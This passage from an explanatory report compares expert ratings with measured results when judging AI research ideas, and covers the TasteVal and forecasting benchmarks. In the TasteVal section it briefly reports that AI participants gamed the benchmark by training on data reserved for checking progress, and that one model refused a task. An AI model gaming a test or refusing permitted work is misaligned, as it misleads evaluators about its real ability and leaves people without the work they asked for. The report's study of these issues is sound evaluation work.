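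A grader's preference for its own style is harder to remove. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models than on other models' work. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favor their own answers, and they recommend that human experts make the final judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar preference when it graded its own proofs. Removing the models' names doesn't solve the problem, because their style remains. Even the human experts could sometimes have guessed which model wrote an answer, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

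A grader from another company can help, but it may favor that company's models instead. The first version of GDPval-AA used only Gemini 3 Pro as a grader, and Artificial Analysis reported testing it for this bias, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models to grade Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work. The panel applies a rubric, and a separate check compares the work with the source documents, which can catch invented facts, an important kind of fault that the rubric might not cover. If the check finds a serious invented fact, the work gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

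Training can also improve a grader. Fan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding verdicts that matched the most common one among its repeated attempts. Its accuracy on the English questions rose from 60.6% with a structured prompt to 68.6%, higher than any of the much larger models in the table. But this method uses no human verdicts, so if the model picks the longer answer in most of its attempts, the training will make it pick that answer more consistently.

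## Research ideas: expert ratings compared with results

HealthBench and GDPval treat experts' opinions of an answer as the ground truth. With a research idea, researchers can also carry out the project and test whether the experts' opinions predicted its results.

### Blind ratings of human and AI ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from people and from a language model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. The study is still useful because a follow-up compared its ratings with finished projects.

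Si and colleagues recruited specialists in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, through social media, group chats and a conference. Participants needed at least one paper at a major AI conference. Forty-nine people wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both but never reviewed their own idea. Each writer had ten days to propose one idea and earned $300, plus a $1,000 bonus if the idea was among the five rated highest. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors, because researchers can test such ideas without much computing power.

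The model read related papers and produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It then compared the distinct ideas in pairs to find the best ones. Si also picked a second set of AI ideas by hand. Reviewers who rate ideas one at a time can't detect that a model repeats its ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of model-written ideas with the ideas in human papers.

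To keep the reviews blind, everybody used the same template, and a model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI ideas were about 30% longer, which may have helped them. Reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and scored the ideas from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
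|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty held up in three statistical tests, while the small human lead in feasibility could easily be due to chance. But the study compared the best of thousands of AI ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

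The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two random halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66.0% of the time at one AI conference and 71.9% at another. Even the best model grader matched the reviewers of the ideas only 53.3% of the time, although it had picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when given one accepted and one rejected conference paper.

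The overall scores correlated strongly with the excitement scores (0.85) but hardly at all with the feasibility scores (0.10). Reviewers were apparently rating how good a project would be if it worked.

### Carrying out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had other researchers carry out some of these ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and each then received a random idea without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method.

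Sixty-six people started and 43 finished, 19 of them with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table compares these scores with the original ratings of the same 43 ideas:

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
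| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas had led by 0.79 points overall and ended 0.56 points behind. That final gap isn't statistically significant when each project counts as one data point. It is significant when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

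The larger drop in scores for AI ideas means that the first ratings were biased in their favor. If the first reviewers had simply been too optimistic, scores for both groups should have fallen by about the same amount. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the difference either, since Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random and didn't choose them for their high scores.

The reviewers' comments help explain the bias. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed they would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, cost a lot to run, or lacked a comparison with earlier work.

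Some AI proposals also included work that was too expensive. One called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the project used a model grader instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human judges. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Leaving out those six didn't change the main result.

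The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to see that a method with an unfamiliar name closely resembles an old one.

Within each group, the first ratings also poorly predicted which projects would do well. The correlation between the first and second overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, the 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas, so the ratings may have had modest predictive value. If the second reviews were as noisy as the first, even a good judge's ratings would have correlated weakly with the results.

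The study's sample limits what it can show. Only one person carried out each idea, so an idea's score partly depends on that person's skill. All the ideas were about prompting, and other kinds of research may be easier or harder to judge in advance. Most of the projects were also mediocre, with both groups averaging slightly below 4, which means "Ok but not good enough" on the review form. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether experts can recognize an exceptional idea, which may matter more to science than ranking ordinary ones.

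The final scores are still expert opinions, though the experts had seen the results. Nobody measured whether other researchers later used the methods.

Benchmarks can reduce noise in expert ratings by keeping only the cases on which experts agree. Anthropic did this for TASTE, a 2026 benchmark that tests how well models predict experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, researchers rated them, and the final set has 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The labels are more consistent than the 2024 ratings, but researchers can agree on a proposal and still be wrong about whether it would work.

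### TasteVal: scoring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores experiments on their results instead of using expert opinion. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Because TasteVal supplies the problem, it tests only experiment design and interpretation.

It has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or building a model that predicts what people prefer. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. It asks for the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean, unseen text, with all languages weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only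 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher might then test whether removing spam helps more than changing the shares.

The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code. Every participant, human or AI, uses the same coding agent, so programming skill gives no direct advantage. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total. Participants see their scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

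Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure is how much computing time the model saves:

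compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed

Both figures are the time taken to reach the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours, and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with the lower score after 40 hours, and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1/4 average to 1. An ordinary average would give 2.1, making the model look about twice as fast as the expert.

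A model gets no credit in this comparison for exceeding the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore first compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human terms.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The 95% interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and results often vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but leaving that task out for everyone gives nearly the same multiplier. The human baseline is fairly demanding because the best expert attempt on each task is compared with the average of the model's six attempts.

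The choice of measure greatly affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, have doubled about every 15 months. Both can be true if extra computing time brings smaller and smaller gains, because a slightly better series of experiments can then reach the expert's final score much sooner.

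Scoring by results doesn't prevent cheating. The most common violation was training on data that participants were supposed to use only to check their progress. An auditing agent looked for violations, and people confirmed the ones it flagged. The agent flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models, including Opus 5.5. But the agent also ran on Opus 5.5, so it may have missed tricks that only a person or a different model would recognize.

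### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal has clear goals and fast, reliable scores, while researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all scores in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The model was also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

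The benchmark also provides little evidence about originality, the quality on which AI ideas did best in 2024. In a model's classification of 540 final submissions by AI systems, none had a component that was new to the literature. The experts also relied on existing methods, with 72% of their submissions combining several, 20% only adjusting one, and 8% changing one substantially. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to improve results, or such tasks may not require new ideas.

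People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score before anyone ran it. They used 1,173 experiments from the benchmark and showed the models the earlier results from the same attempt. They compared the models with a simple rule that predicts the score will stay the same. Random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be, and they estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine times each. The best models closed about half the gap between the simple rule and the limit. This is much better than the reviewers' near-zero correlations, but the task was also easier, because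 a new experiment is often a small change to one whose result the model has already seen.

### Forecasting

Forecasting extends this kind of test to elections, prices, wars and other events. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a new method has a 70% chance of beating the standard one. If she says 70%, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If her belief is right, her expected score is

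0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely but says 90%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. She does best by stating her real belief. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, gives this as a reason to use the Brier score.

But one outcome can't show who is the better forecaster. In the example, the person who says 90% gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. On questions like this one, the honest forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 80 independent outcomes.

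ForecastBench uses events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data, as Epoch AI explains. Tests on past events are less trustworthy, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many such studies report that information about the outcome may have leaked to the model. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the others from sources such as economic databases. One question, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reproduces, was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025.

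ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

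The human side of this comparison is weak because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that the newest models and the original superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the scores have to be adjusted for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a set of AI systems that keeps improving is being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

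Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price by 11 August. A system could therefore do well on these questions just by copying the price.

FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, has a current human baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (these aren't Brier scores). The lead was far too small to be statistically significant, and was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system, so the gap between the teams was smaller than the gap between the best individuals.

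### The price of waiting for results

In the idea studies, results cost much more to obtain than opinions. In the 2024 study, each idea received two to four reviews at $25 each, or $50 to $100 in total. In the 2025 study, a typical participant earned about $2,060 for 103 hours of work, plus a $600 bonus. Adding four or five reviews at $50 each brought the cost of one finished project to about $2,900, not counting computing. Si and colleagues could have had experts rate 30 to 60 more ideas for that amount.

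Results also take longer to get than ratings. Reviewers had a week to finish their reviews, but carrying out an idea took up to three months. Systems have to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. By the time the results arrive, a newer model may have replaced the one being tested.

A good idea can fail through bad luck or poor work, so a fair test may need several attempts at it. Jaffe and Sherburn could run six attempts per model on each task because the AI attempts were cheap. If three people had separately carried out each of the 43 ideas, it would have taken more than 13,000 hours, or over six years for one full-time employee. Forecasters can average out luck over hundreds of questions with much less work, since the events happen anyway.

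The greatest advantage of expert ratings is that an expert can rate almost any answer today, including an idea that might take 20 years to prove useful. Scoring by results works only if the result arrives soon enough and people can agree on what it was. Si and colleagues chose prompting ideas partly because researchers could finish them in three months, and most of the TasteVal tasks take less than ten minutes to score. These choices make the tests practical but exclude much of the research that people most want to judge in advance.

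Some results can never be observed. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on traditional questions, but asks whether they can handle conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns what would have happened if they had won. A laboratory that funds only one of two research projects has the same problem, because it never sees the other's result.

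A laboratory can partly solve this by also carrying out some ideas that experts rated poorly. Suppose it has 100 ideas, carries out the ten with the highest ratings, and four succeed. The laboratory can't tell whether the ratings helped, because four of any ten might have succeeded. If it also carries out ten of the others at random and only one succeeds, that is some evidence that the ratings helped. But if the ratings were useless, at least four of the five successes would still be in the top-rated group about 15% of the time. At the 2025 study's rates, these 20 projects would cost about $58,000.
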